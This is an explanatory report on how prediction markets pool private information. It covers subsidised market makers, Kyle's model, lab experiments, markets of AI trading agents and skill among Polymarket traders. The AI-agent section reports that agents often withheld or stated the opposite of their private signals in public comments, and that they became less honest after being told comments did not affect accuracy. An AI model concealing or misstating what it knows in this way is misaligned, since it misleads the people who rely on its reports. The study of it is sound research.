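Suppose the hundred evaluators trade one after another in a market that opens at their shared prior of 40%, and that an investigation will later settle the question. The first evaluator has not seen the transcript and lowers the price to 33%. The second has seen it, knows what the first trade meant, and combines both pieces of evidence to raise the price to 75%. The third has not seen the transcript and lowers the price to 68%. A vote among these three would favour no by two to one. After ten evaluators have traded, three of whom have seen the transcript, the price is 94% regardless of the order in which they traded.

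With *b* at $100, the first evaluator expects to earn about $1 and the second about $36, so the largest rewards go to those with the most unusual evidence. The asker doesn't need to know how common the transcript is, but the evaluators do, because an evaluator who misjudges this will misread the earlier trades.

*b* determines how much the sponsor pays for this information. An evaluator who can trade first expects a search for a transcript to be worth about $5.90. If the evaluator would search only for an expected gain of at least $1, *b* must be at least $17. Later evaluators have less reason to search, because the price already reflects some of what they would find.

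A larger *b* also makes the price harder to move. In a market that opens at 50%, a trader who spends $100 on yes contracts can raise the price to almost 100% if *b* is $10, but only to 55% if *b* is $1,000. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which a few shares can swing the price when liquidity is low, but the price may converge slowly when it is high. In the field market studied in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022), *b* was 150 points and traders started with 1,000, so one trader could move a price from 50% to above 99.9%.

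### Markets without a subsidy

Without a sponsor, one trader's profit is another's loss. Ostrovsky points out that rational traders with a common prior would then not trade at all, a result that goes back to Milgrom and Stokey (1982).

Suppose an evaluator who has seen the transcript values a yes contract at 80 cents and offers another evaluator 60 cents for it. The other evaluator has not seen the transcript and, before the offer, values the contract at 33 cents. Only someone who has seen the transcript would make this offer, and an evaluator who realises this now values the contract at 75 cents and refuses. If the seller did accept, the buyer would learn that the seller has not seen the transcript and would lower their own valuation to 75 cents too, so there is no price at which both expect a profit.

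Traders in real markets can also profit from people who trade to reduce a risk, for entertainment, or because they overrate their own judgment. Albert Kyle's 1985 model has three kinds of participant. Informed traders know something about the asset's value, and noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at the asset's expected value given that total. They can't tell an informed order from a random one, so informed traders can hide among the noise traders.

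Suppose that, in Kyle's model of a single round of trading, an asset's value and the noise traders' total order both follow bell curves. The market makers' uncertainty about the value has a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In equilibrium, the price rises by half a cent for each share ordered. The best order for an informed trader who knows that the asset is worth $10 more than its current price is 1,000 shares. On average, this order raises the price by $5, halfway to the true value, and earns $5,000. Buying 2,000 shares would raise the price by the full $10 and leave no profit.

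If the random orders were twice as large, the informed trader would buy twice as many shares and earn twice as much, but the price would still move halfway to the true value. So more noise doesn't make the price less informative in this model, although the noise traders lose more. When trading continues over many rounds, the price approaches the true value by the end. Bossaerts and colleagues add that this happens sooner when several informed traders compete.

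In Kyle's model, noise traders, who trade at random, pay for the information, whereas in an LMSR market the sponsor does. A specialised question, such as whether a particular model held back in testing, is unlikely to attract many noise traders, so its sponsor would probably have to subsidise the market.

### When the price must reveal what the traders know

The panel's market works because each evaluator's evidence moves the price in a clear direction. A market can fail when evidence doesn't do this, as in Kong's example of two private coin flips, where meta-predictions also fail. Suppose two evaluators, Alice and Bob, each see one flip, and a contract pays $1 if the results match. Both value the contract at 50 cents whatever they have seen, so if the market opens at that price, nobody trades.

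Ostrovsky proves which contracts can fail in this way. A contract is non-separable if there is some prior and some price for which two things are true:

- Every trader, whatever they have seen, expects the contract to be worth that price.
- The contract may in fact be worth something else.

All other contracts are separable. If a contract is separable, its price approaches the value that the traders' pooled information implies, for every prior and in every equilibrium. If it is non-separable, the price fails to do so for at least one prior and one equilibrium. Both results hold for markets with scoring rules such as the LMSR and for markets like Kyle's.

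The proof for scoring rules uses an imaginary outsider who has no private information but watches every trade. This outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. Suppose they settled while two different values of the contract were still possible. By separability, some trader would then have evidence that the price was wrong and could expect to earn more than some fixed amount by correcting it, however late in the market. A trader who never took that profit would not be maximising earnings, so this can't be an equilibrium.

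Many useful contracts are separable, including any that pays in exactly one possible situation and any whose value rises with the sum of the traders' signals. The panel's pooled probability is of the second kind, because it rises with the number of evaluators who have seen the transcript.

The sponsor can sometimes fix a non-separable question by selling different contracts. In the coin example, it could sell one contract for each of the four possible pairs of results. If Alice has heads, she values the contract on two heads at 50 cents rather than the opening 25, and buys it. If she has tails, she knows it is worthless and sells it. Bob can work out what she saw from either trade.

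Even a small bias in the coins would break the exact tie. If both coins land heads 51% of the time, Alice values the matching contract at 51 cents when she has heads and 49 when she has tails, so Bob could work out her result from an honest price. Ostrovsky leaves partly open whether strategic traders always reveal enough in such near-ties.

The guarantee also depends on how traders handle uncertainty. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that a small change in the traders' private information can make a separable contract non-separable. They find that letting traders buy extra signals fixes this, and that nearly every contract works if the signals are cheap enough. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) consider traders who have imprecise beliefs and avoid bets whose odds they can't assess. Such traders may fail to pool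 their information even with a separable contract, and the market maker's opening price can affect the outcome. An experiment with people supported both predictions.

### Hurrying, waiting and bluffing

Ostrovsky's theorem concerns where the price ends up after an unlimited series of trades. A trader with several chances to trade must also decide when to reveal what they know, and may learn from others by waiting.

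Suppose Alice can trade first and third in the panel's market, and Bob can trade only in between. Alice has seen the transcript, *b* is $100 and the price opens at 40%. She can trade honestly at once, say nothing until Bob has traded, or bluff by first lowering the price to 33%, as if she had not seen the transcript, and correcting it later. If Bob takes a bluff at face value and reads nothing into silence, she expects the following:

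| Alice's plan | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Trade honestly at once | $33.5 |
| Wait for Bob, then trade | $30.1 |
| Bluff, then correct the price | $28.5 |

Waiting is worse because Bob may also have seen the transcript, and if he has, he would collect part of the reward for it. Signals that overlap in this way are called substitutes. A 2010 paper by Chen, Dimitrov, Sami and others, as summarised by Ostrovsky, found that honest trading at every opportunity is an equilibrium under the LMSR if the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. The panel's signals meet this condition.

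Two pieces of evidence are complements if each is worth more when combined with the other. The results of the two slightly biased coins are an extreme case. If Alice has heads and trades honestly right away, she expects to earn about 2 cents for moving the price from 50.02% to 51%. Bob then knows both results and earns about $69. If Alice waits, Bob has to trade knowing only his own result, and she earns the $69 instead.

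She might do even better by bluffing. If she has heads but moves the price to 49%, and Bob trusts her trade, he will conclude that she has tails and push the price almost all the way in the wrong direction, which makes her correction even more profitable. If Bob expects this, he will ignore her first trade, so her information doesn't reach the price until the end.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) states the general rule for this order of trading. If the signals are substitutes, there is an equilibrium in which Alice reveals hers in her first trade. If they are complements, there is one in which Bob reveals his and Alice waits for her last trade. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) extends the result for complements to any number of traders. If the signals are strongly complementary, every equilibrium is "all-delay". Traders reveal their signals in the order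 of their last opportunities to trade, and each trader after the first reveals nothing until the previous one in that order has run out of opportunities.

A sponsor who needs a forecast early could therefore get little from a market in which each trader holds one piece of a puzzle. Paying less for later trades would encourage people to trade sooner, but no ordinary discount would persuade Alice to take 2 cents now over $69 later. Giving each trader only one chance to trade would remove the reason to wait, although the first trader would still have little to gain from finding evidence. The market may also pay late traders for information that is no longer useful. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* gives the example of traders close to the source who learn the outcome moments before everyone else and take a guaranteed profit. The sponsor can prevent this by closing the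 market before the outcome is announced.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers decide who knows what, so they can compare the price with the value that the traders' pooled information implies. The best-known such experiment is in Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988). Twelve people in each market traded an asset that paid a different amount in each of three states, X, Y and Z. If the true state was Z, half of the traders learned that it was not X and half that it was not Y, so they could work out the state only by combining their information.

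In one version, the asset paid 50, 240 or 490, with equal probability. Suppose it is worth 50. Traders who know only that it is not worth 240 value it at 270, the average of 50 and 490, while those who know only that it is not worth 490 value it at 145. If nobody learns from the price, the first group will buy from the second at up to 270. To find the true value, traders must notice that nobody will pay more than 270, although someone who had ruled out 50 would pay up to 365. They can then conclude that nobody has ruled out 50, so the asset must be worth 50.

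Plott and Sunder varied two features of their markets. The first was whether all traders received the same payment in a given state. In one market where payments differed, state Z paid some people 300, others 200 and others 60. The second was whether traders had a single asset or a separate contract for each state. When payments differed and there was only one asset, prices revealed very little private information. Changing either feature seemed to be enough to bring prices close to the value implied by everyone's combined information.

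Three decades later, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated the two successful designs with 144 participants and four times as much data, and neither worked reliably. Averaged over both designs, prices were closer to what traders would pay if they used only their own information than to the true value. By their calculation, someone who was 90% sure before the two studies that such markets pool information better than this should be less than 2% sure after both. The calculation assumes that any true effect is as large as the one Plott and Sunder reported.

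They then combined the two features, which the original study had not done.

| | Payments differ between traders | Everyone receives the same payment |
|---|---|---|
| One asset | Failed in the original study | Worked in the original study but not in the replication |
| One contract per state | Worked in the original study but not in the replication | Worked in the new experiment |

In all eight sessions of the new experiment, the final prices for each state were closer to the true value than to the price expected from traders who ignored each other's information. The average distance was 48 from the true value and 127 from the other price. Corgnet and colleagues note that most real prediction markets also have both features, but warn that their result needs independent replication.

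Separate contracts make the traders' task easier because each trader knows that one of the contracts is worthless. Someone who has ruled out X can sell the X contract without working out what anyone else knows. When an asset pays every trader the same amount, a high bid can only mean that the bidder has favourable information, whereas if payments differ, it might mean that the asset pays that bidder more.

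Participants still needed practice. In one market, the contract on state Z was worth 525 whenever Z was the true state, but its average price was 230 the first time this happened and 510 the fifth time. In that last round, the worthless contract on X still sold for 63 on average, almost exactly what it would be worth to someone who knew that the state was not Y but had learned nothing from the other traders.

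Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) conclude in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, the published version of the study, that people should expect markets to pool information only in limited circumstances. A larger body of evidence is consistent with this conclusion. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, developed a method for estimating how much of the traders' information a price contains. According to Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Page and Siemroth applied the method to 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices contained almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

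The simple average of the coin forecasters' estimates had a similar weakness. Unlike people who report separately, traders can learn from each other's actions, but in these experiments they evidently learned much less this way than the theory predicts.

### Correcting for what everybody knows

Public information can also do harm. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) released a public signal in a laboratory market where traders could buy private information. Traders then bought less private information, and prices became less informative, mainly because traders gave the public signal too much weight. The experiment suggests that they did so partly for strategic reasons. A trader who hopes to resell an asset cares what others will pay for it, and everyone knows that the others have seen the public signal. An evaluator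 paid for agreeing with a colleague is in much the same position, and does best by moving towards the shared prior.

*Pari-mutuel information aggregation mechanisms with public knowledge* (Bullen and McKenzie) found a similar bias in betting pools, where the winners divide all the money staked. In the experiments reported in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022), prices settled at a customary level that had no correlation with the asset's value. Because these prices were fairly stable, an observer could easily have mistaken them for a well-founded consensus.

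Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, proposed a way to correct for public information in small groups' predictions. Participants take part in an information market and also play a coordination game, in which they do best by choosing what others choose. Because this game is poor at drawing out private information, it is a good way to find out what is public. A formula then adjusts for the public information and combines the participants' decisions.

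The panel shows how much such an adjustment can matter. Suppose an asker combines the hundred reports by multiplying their odds, as if each report were independent evidence. The thirty reports of 80% have odds of 4 to 1, and the seventy reports of 33% have odds of about 1 to 2. Although the answer is yes, the product implies a probability of yes of about 0.03%, because the asker has counted the shared 40% a hundred times.

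Now suppose that a coordination game has revealed the shared 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The asker can divide each report's odds by these shared odds, multiply the results together, and then multiply by the shared odds once. Each report from an evaluator who has seen the transcript now multiplies the combined odds by 6, and each of the other reports multiplies them by 0.74. The final odds make it almost certain that the answer is yes.

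*Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Information-Aggregation Mechanisms* reports that the adjusted forecast was more accurate than the market's own in experiments run by Chen, Fine and Huberman. On the panel, however, the calculation is valid only if the evaluators found the transcript independently. If one evaluator had found it and sent it to twenty-nine others, multiplying the odds by 6 thirty times would count one discovery as thirty, when the evidence would support a probability of only about 80%.

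## Can AI agents pool private information by trading?

A market of AI agents can fail to pool information for two reasons, which have different remedies. The agents may hold different evidence but be unable to infer it from each other's trades, or they may all know the same things, which leaves nothing to pool. Galanis studied the first problem by giving AI traders private signals. Other researchers have run markets among copies of one model that had no private signals.

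### Three traders and three signals

In each of Galanis's markets, three AI traders traded on whether a company's profit would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in one country would exceed 1 million, and each signal was equally likely to be yes or no. Every trader knew how the signals determined the answer but saw only some of the signals. Together, the traders always had enough information to be certain of the answer.

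The agents took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, trading with an LMSR market maker. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so the agents didn't need to calculate this. Galanis used four kinds of market, all with separable contracts, so in theory the price should reach the contract's true value in all four.

| Market | Each trader sees | The contract pays if | Actual signals | Prices set by three perfect reasoners |
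|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two signals are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 75%, 100%, 100% |
| Medium | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 25%, 50%, 0% |
| Hard | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 25%, 50%, 100% |
| Very hard | Two signals | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 50%, 50%, 0% |

In the easy market, the traders are Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice sees that the first signal is yes. The contract pays if at least one of the other two is also yes, which has a 75% chance, so she moves the price to 75%. If she had seen a no, she would have moved it to 25%, so Bob can tell from the price what she saw. His own signal is also yes, and two are enough for the contract to pay, so he raises the price to 100% and Carol's signal makes no difference.

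In the very hard market, each trader sees every signal except one. Alice can't see the first, Bob can't see the second and Carol can't see the third. Alice sees two yeses. If the signal hidden from her is no, exactly two are yes and the contract pays. If it is yes, all three are and the contract is worthless, so she sets the price at 50%. Bob is in the same position and leaves the price there.

Carol also sees two yeses, but she can do better than 50% by working out what Bob would have done if the third signal were no:

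- Alice's price of 50% means that she saw at least one yes. If she had seen two noes, she would have known that the contract was worthless.
- If the third signal were no, the yes that Alice saw must have been the second signal. Bob could see that the first signal was yes, so he would have known that exactly two were yes and raised the price to 100%.
- Bob left the price alone, so the third signal is yes. All three are yes, and Carol should lower the price to 0%.

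Carol's evidence is that Bob didn't make a trade, which is useful only if Bob understood Alice's trade. The market is a version of a well-known puzzle in which people can see the colour of everyone's hat but their own. When Galanis asked the models about this puzzle in separate sessions, they described it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

### How close the prices came to the truth

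The first wave, in January 2026, used eight models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Galanis grouped them into twelve teams, eight of which were three copies of one model, and ran 1,772 markets. The median price of the correct outcome was almost 100% in the easy and medium markets, 73% in the hard ones and 50% in the very hard ones.

The medium result is weaker evidence of pooling than it looks, because Carol always trades last and her signal in that market is "no", which tells her the answer whatever the others have done. In the easy market, Carol would leave the price at 75% if she ignored the earlier trades, so a final price near 100% requires at least one trader to have learned from another.

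Some of the errors were also very large, which the medians do not show. The mean squared error of the final prices was 0.266, only slightly lower than the 0.274 of the opening prices, which Galanis had set at 30%, 50% or 70% without regard to the answer. A price of 50% in every market would have had a lower error, 0.25. Traders lost £46 each on average, whereas perfect reasoners would have earned £25.

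More capable teams had smaller errors on average, mostly because they avoided extreme mistakes, but the typical market hardly improved. Some successes were probably luck. The weakest teams' prices drifted towards 75% in both the hard and very hard markets, although the answer was yes in one and no in the other.

People have similar limits. Galanis cites a laboratory version of the hat puzzle by Weber (2001), in which almost everyone behaved as theory predicts in the simplest case, but far fewer did when the puzzle required more steps. In another set of games, Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93% of participants acted rationally, but only 44% also expected others to be rational and to expect the same of others, and only 22% reasoned one level further. Galanis concludes that AI agents reach about the same depth as people, but the comparison is loose because no people traded in these four markets.

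The results may also be too pessimistic about other kinds of evidence. On the panel of one hundred evaluators, the signals are independent once the answer is fixed. If the earlier evaluators traded correctly, the next one can treat the current price as a summary of the earlier evidence and adjust it for their own, without working out who saw what. Galanis's markets lack this independence. In the hard market, for example, if the answer is no and two signals are yes, the third must be no. A trader therefore has to work out which signals produced the price.

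### Why talking did not help

The agents could post public comments in half of the markets. In the very hard market, one honest comment from Alice that the second and third signals were both yes would have been enough for Bob to know that all three were. But comments had no significant effect on accuracy overall, and the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small average benefit.

The agents often withheld their signals. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the traders, judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or stated the opposite. The odds of a less honest comment were almost four times as high in the very hard markets as in the easy ones. The agents were therefore less open where openness would have helped most. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, but this alone is weak evidence of secrecy because public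 comments may be shorter for other reasons.

Hiding a signal can be profitable for a trader who will trade again, but these agents don't appear to have planned it. They were more honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where rounds 3 and 6 are not the last. The prompt gave 3, 6 and 9 as the possible lengths of a market, so the agents may have reacted to those numbers. Alice and Bob did not become clearly more honest on their own last turns, when revealing a signal could no longer reduce their profits.

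Telling the agents to maximise their profit over all rounds, instead of only the current one, made no significant difference to accuracy or honesty. Longer markets were not significantly more accurate either. The opening price had no detectable effect on average, but in the very hard markets the worst errors were larger when that price was closer to the truth.

Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets with a prompt that summarised the first wave's findings, including which trading position had been most profitable and that comments had not affected accuracy. This feedback didn't significantly improve accuracy or profits, but it more than doubled the odds of a less honest comment. An agent told that comments don't affect accuracy has little reason to share what it knows.

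### Newer models in the same markets

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares these markets with the first wave. A final price is close to the truth if it is within 10 percentage points of the right value, and confidently wrong if it is more than 90 points away.

| Market | Close to the truth, January | April | Near 50%, January | April | Confidently wrong, January | April |
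|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 81% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Medium | 69% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% | 8% | 8% | 26% | 19% |
| Very hard | 19% | 17% | 38% | 66% | 30% | 10% |

The newer models did better in the first three markets. In the very hard market they were right no more often than the older models, but prices near 50%, which are uninformative but not misleading, largely replaced confident errors.

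Most of this change had already happened in the first wave. In the very hard markets, the four most capable January teams ended near 50% in 56% of cases and were confidently wrong in 9%. They were close to the truth in 32 of 144 markets, compared with 24 of 144 for the April models, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Galanis interprets the prices near 50% as a failure to infer what others know, but they could also be a sensible response to unreliable partners. Suppose Carol can follow the whole argument but thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that Bob can. His decision to leave the price alone is then weak evidence, and the right price is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. She should keep the price above 40% as long as she puts Bob's chance of understanding below one in three. Nothing in the agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they thought this way, but we can't tell from the final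 price alone whether a trader doesn't understand or doubts that the others do. To find out, a researcher could pair an AI trader with programs that always trade correctly, and tell the trader that they do.

### A market less accurate than its traders

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) is mainly about long-running markets, but it also provides another test of pooling. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 traded with each other for ten rounds on whether an event would happen. Its true probability was either 5% or 95%. Each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability, so a typical trader in the 5% case might see ten successes.

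These signals are much easier to combine than hats, because the best estimate is essentially the overall share of successes. A trader using only their own 200 draws would miss the true probability by about 1.3 percentage points on average, and a simple average of the ten traders' estimates would miss by about 0.5. When the event was four days away, the final market price missed by 2.0 points, so the market was less accurate than a typical trader would have been alone. When the event was two years away and traders earned no interest on their contracts, it missed by 2.8 points.

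The errors grew as trading went on. In the four-day markets, the final price was also 1.6 points away from the average probability that the traders themselves stated. So at least part of the problem was that they didn't keep trading until the price matched their beliefs, which is different from failing to work out what others know. Maresca had told the traders to have a medium or high tolerance for risk, and a cautious trader may not think a gap of one or two points is worth a large bet. An asker who only wanted the probability would have done better to average the agents' first estimates.

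### Ten copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets whose traders had no private signals. Ten copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B traded on TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. In each of three rounds, every copy saw the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than that answer's price, a fixed formula set a bet that grew with the difference. The copies started with $100 each and carried their winnings and losses across 50 questions.

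The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. By the usual formula, ten such copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and so are a thousand. Adding copies didn't help the market, whose accuracy was between 66% and 70% with 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies. A single copy outside the market was right 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, though Begin and colleagues write that the market fails to match a single agent.

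The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.59 even when they answered separately, without a market, so watching the same price was not the only reason they made the same mistakes. Another market mechanism would not have solved the problem, because each copy had read the same question and learned from the same training data.

In *Machine Spirits* (2026), six language models forecast an asset's price over 50 periods, and their forecasts determined that price. Each model had access to past prices and its own forecasts and earnings. According to Galanis, some groups settled on the asset's underlying value and others produced speculative bubbles, with advanced models exploiting weaker ones. Such experiments show how models respond to each other's expectations, but not whether a market can draw out a fact that only one of them has.

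### What preference training does

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training. Developers usually first train a model on example answers. Many then train it on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The study compared models before and after direct preference optimization, one form of preference training. The table shows three of these before-and-after comparisons.

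| Model | Training | Error correlation | Independent forecasters that ten copies are worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | Examples only | 0.56 | 1.7 | 64.4% |
| | With preferences | 0.80 | 1.2 | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | Examples only | 0.47 | 1.9 | 67.9% |
| | With preferences | 0.75 | 1.3 | 78.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Examples only | 0.18 | 3.8 | 54.3% |
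| | With preferences | 0.64 | 1.5 | 58.8% |

The correlation rose in all three pairs. Begin and colleagues suggest that preference training concentrates a model's answers on the kind that raters favour, so copies are more likely to give the same one. The two Tulu pairs are better evidence than the last pair, even though the last pair shows the largest rise, because its model was right only 54% of the time before preference training. That is close to guessing, and guesses are largely uncorrelated.

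That last pair also shows why the number of independent forecasters is a poor measure of a group's quality. Ten people tossing coins have uncorrelated errors and count as ten forecasters, although they know nothing. Begin and colleagues suggest that trading platforms monitor this number, but platforms would have to consider it together with accuracy.

Preference training may therefore be worth the lost variety. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 67.9% before preference training to 78.1% after it. If three forecasters were each right 67.9% of the time and their errors were fully independent, their majority vote would be right only 75.7% of the time. Begin and colleagues don't specify whether the 67.9% and 78.1% figures come from markets or from single agents, so it is unclear how much preference training changes a market's accuracy.

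They also tried to make the traders more varied. Adding randomness reduced the correlation between the traders' answers, but at the highest setting, where the correlation fell to 0.21, accuracy dropped to 62%. Giving the copies different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73% with roles and 70% without, which is not a reliable difference. Using models from different families worked best, with an average correlation of 0.40 between families compared with 0.68 within them. But ten traders with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to only 2.2 independent forecasters. TruthfulQA may make all these correlations unusually high, because its questions target false claims that many models have learned from the same sources.

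Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate in which the copies read each other's arguments before answering again. With nine honest copies and one that argued for the wrong answer, the debate was right 74% of the time and the market 68%, although the margins of error overlap. With one honest copy and nine dishonest ones, the debate's accuracy fell to 44% and the market's to 60%. Unlike Galanis's traders, honest debaters had no profits to protect and so no reason to withhold what they knew, but the debate also exposed them to misleading arguments.

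### Finding out which problem a group has

An asker who controls the agents can find out why a market failed by giving a single agent all the members' evidence. In Galanis's very hard market, this agent would only have to count three yeses. If the single agent does much better than the market, the members had useful information but trading did not combine it. If it does no better than one ordinary member, the members had nothing different to contribute.

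In the first case, the asker can skip the market and collect the evidence directly, or sell a separate contract for each possible combination of signals. Plott and Sunder found that separate contracts helped human traders pool their information, although in later experiments they worked reliably only when every trader also received the same payment. Galanis did not test them with AI traders. In the second case, neither step would help, and the asker would have to have the agents read different documents or run different searches, so that one of them might find something the others missed.

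It is impossible to collect the evidence directly when the agents belong to competing owners or have their own reasons to conceal it. A market is more useful in these cases because it pays agents for information they would otherwise withhold, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet until they have traded.

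## Who moves prices in real prediction markets, and can insiders be told from skilled traders?

Researchers know who had which evidence in a laboratory market because they handed it out, but on a real exchange they have to infer it from the trades. Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, makes this possible by recording every trade on a public blockchain. Its accounts are pseudonymous, and one person can have several. Polymarket's main competitor is Kalshi, a US exchange that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates.

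*Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. It concludes that an informed minority, not the crowd, makes the prices accurate. Gómez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, puts this minority at about 3% of accounts. These traders earn persistent profits and do most of the price discovery. The others produce most of the trading volume but do not improve accuracy, and their losses pay for the minority's profits.

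News reports give the minority's size as either 3.14% or 3.5% of accounts. The 3.14% figure covers only skilled traders. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, lists skilled traders as 3.1% of accounts and market makers as another 0.1%. Market makers here are traders who post standing offers for others to accept, unlike the automated program in an LMSR market. Digital Today reports the two groups' combined share, about 3.2%, as "less than 3.5 percent".

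### Separating skill from luck

An account can make money by luck, so profit is a poor sign of information. Gómez-Cram and colleagues compared each account's profit with 10,000 simulated profits, each calculated from the same trades but with buying or selling chosen at random. LeCompte notes that the analysis covered accounts with at least ten trades.

Suppose an account makes ten trades, each for 100 contracts at 50 cents, and is right eight times. It earns $300. Picking sides at random would earn at least that much 5.5% of the time, so the profit could easily be luck. An account that is right 16 times out of 20 has the same success rate, but random picks would do at least as well only 0.6% of the time.

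One large win is weak evidence of skill in this test, because if an account made nearly all its money on a single trade, about half of the random versions would include the same win. This is probably why the top earners and the skilled traders are mostly different accounts, with an overlap of 12%.

The test also misses some traders with excellent information. Someone who learns of a military raid, opens an account, places one large bet and never trades again has made too few trades to be included in the analysis. Even if the account were included, the test could not distinguish a single correct bet from luck.

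Gómez-Cram and colleagues checked the classification against the same accounts' results on other events. According to LeCompte, 44% of the skilled traders again qualified as skilled. About 60% of the "lucky winners", who had made money without passing the test, lost money in the second sample. That is close to the 67% of all accounts that lost money overall, as expected if the lucky winners' earlier profits were luck.

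If the whole group had just been lucky, perhaps 3% would have qualified again, about the same share as among accounts in general. Since 44% did, at least 42% of the group must have been skilled. The share would be that low only if every skilled account qualified again. If only 60% of them did, about 72% of the group would be skilled. Many of the roughly 54,000 accounts in the group therefore probably had a real advantage, but some were lucky.

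Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about whether traders' performance persists. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, they examined 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that monthly performance was only modestly persistent. They warn that even this may reflect sample selection rather than skill. For example, traders who do badly may stop trading, leaving mostly those who did well in a comparison over time.

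### What the skilled traders add to prices

Gómez-Cram and colleagues support their claim about price discovery by showing that the skilled accounts' buying and selling predicted both short-term price moves and final outcomes. A CoinDesk report, reprinted by The WinePress in *Insider Trading*, adds that prices were closer to the correct outcome when skilled traders made up a larger share of the trading, especially near the end of a market. The skilled traders were also the first to react to events such as Federal Reserve announcements and company earnings, while other traders showed little consistent reaction.

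The first result is partly built into the method, since an account counts as skilled because its trades tended to win. It is informative only for trades the researchers did not use to classify the account. The causation in the second result could be reversed, because skilled traders might prefer to trade when an outcome is becoming clear. The third result has neither problem, but it concerns public news. Someone who reads an earnings report ten seconds before everyone else makes the price accurate sooner, while a trader with private information can make it accurate when it would otherwise have stayed wrong.

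A trader can also be skilled without knowing anything about a particular event. Suppose people regularly pay 10 cents for contracts on events that happen only 7% of the time. An account that always sells these contracts would eventually pass the random-direction test. Its trades would help correct a general bias in prices, but it would have no private information about any of the events.

Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly used limit orders, which are filled only if someone accepts the stated price, while unsuccessful traders mostly used market orders, which are filled immediately at the best price available. So some of the successful traders' profits could come from patience, because impatient traders accept worse prices.

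The two studies also report different but compatible figures on who makes the money. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that skilled traders and market makers together took over 30% of all profits, while Akey and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5%. Both can be true because the largest winners and the skilled traders are mostly different accounts. In the first study, up to 70% of profits went to winners whose success the test could not distinguish from luck, so not all of the losers' money went to informed traders.

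### What the other 97% contribute

The 3.14% refers to all Polymarket accounts over three years, which gives 54,000. Futurism's *If You Bet on Polymarket, This New Study May Cause You Physical Pain* puts the group at around 21,000 people by applying the percentage to the site's 700,000 monthly users instead. A group of 54,000 is hundreds of times larger than most groups on which researchers have tested pivoting or the surprisingly popular rule.

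These accounts also did not all trade on the same questions. The data cover 98,906 events, according to The Jerusalem Post. The skilled traders on an election may be different people from those on a football match, and each price could combine the evidence of one skilled trader or several hundred. The 3.14% figure does not distinguish between these cases, so prices could still depend on knowledge spread across many people, even if most accounts contribute none of it.

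The other objection is that informed traders may need uninformed ones. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* says that a small market might perform better without noise traders, because they push prices away from the right value, but that informed trading would then be less profitable, so people would have less reason to collect information. Advisor Perspectives (2026) similarly argues that Polymarket can exist and produce a price because its losers wrongly think they know something.

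If the 97% left, the 3% could trade only with each other, so on average they would earn nothing and have to pay for their own research. As in Kyle's model, the uninformed traders contribute money instead of evidence. A subsidy could replace that money, but we can't tell from Polymarket's data how accurate its prices would then be.

### Other ways to find the informed

Bossaerts and colleagues used Kyle's model to identify informed traders in a field market, looking for those whose trades added a significant amount of information to the price. The remaining traders, taken together, affected prices as noise traders would. The researchers reproduced these results on data from other prediction markets and concluded that they strongly support Kyle's model. Because this method measures a trader's effect on the price rather than the trader's profit, it is less likely than the random-direction test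 to credit someone who merely sold overpriced contracts to impatient buyers.

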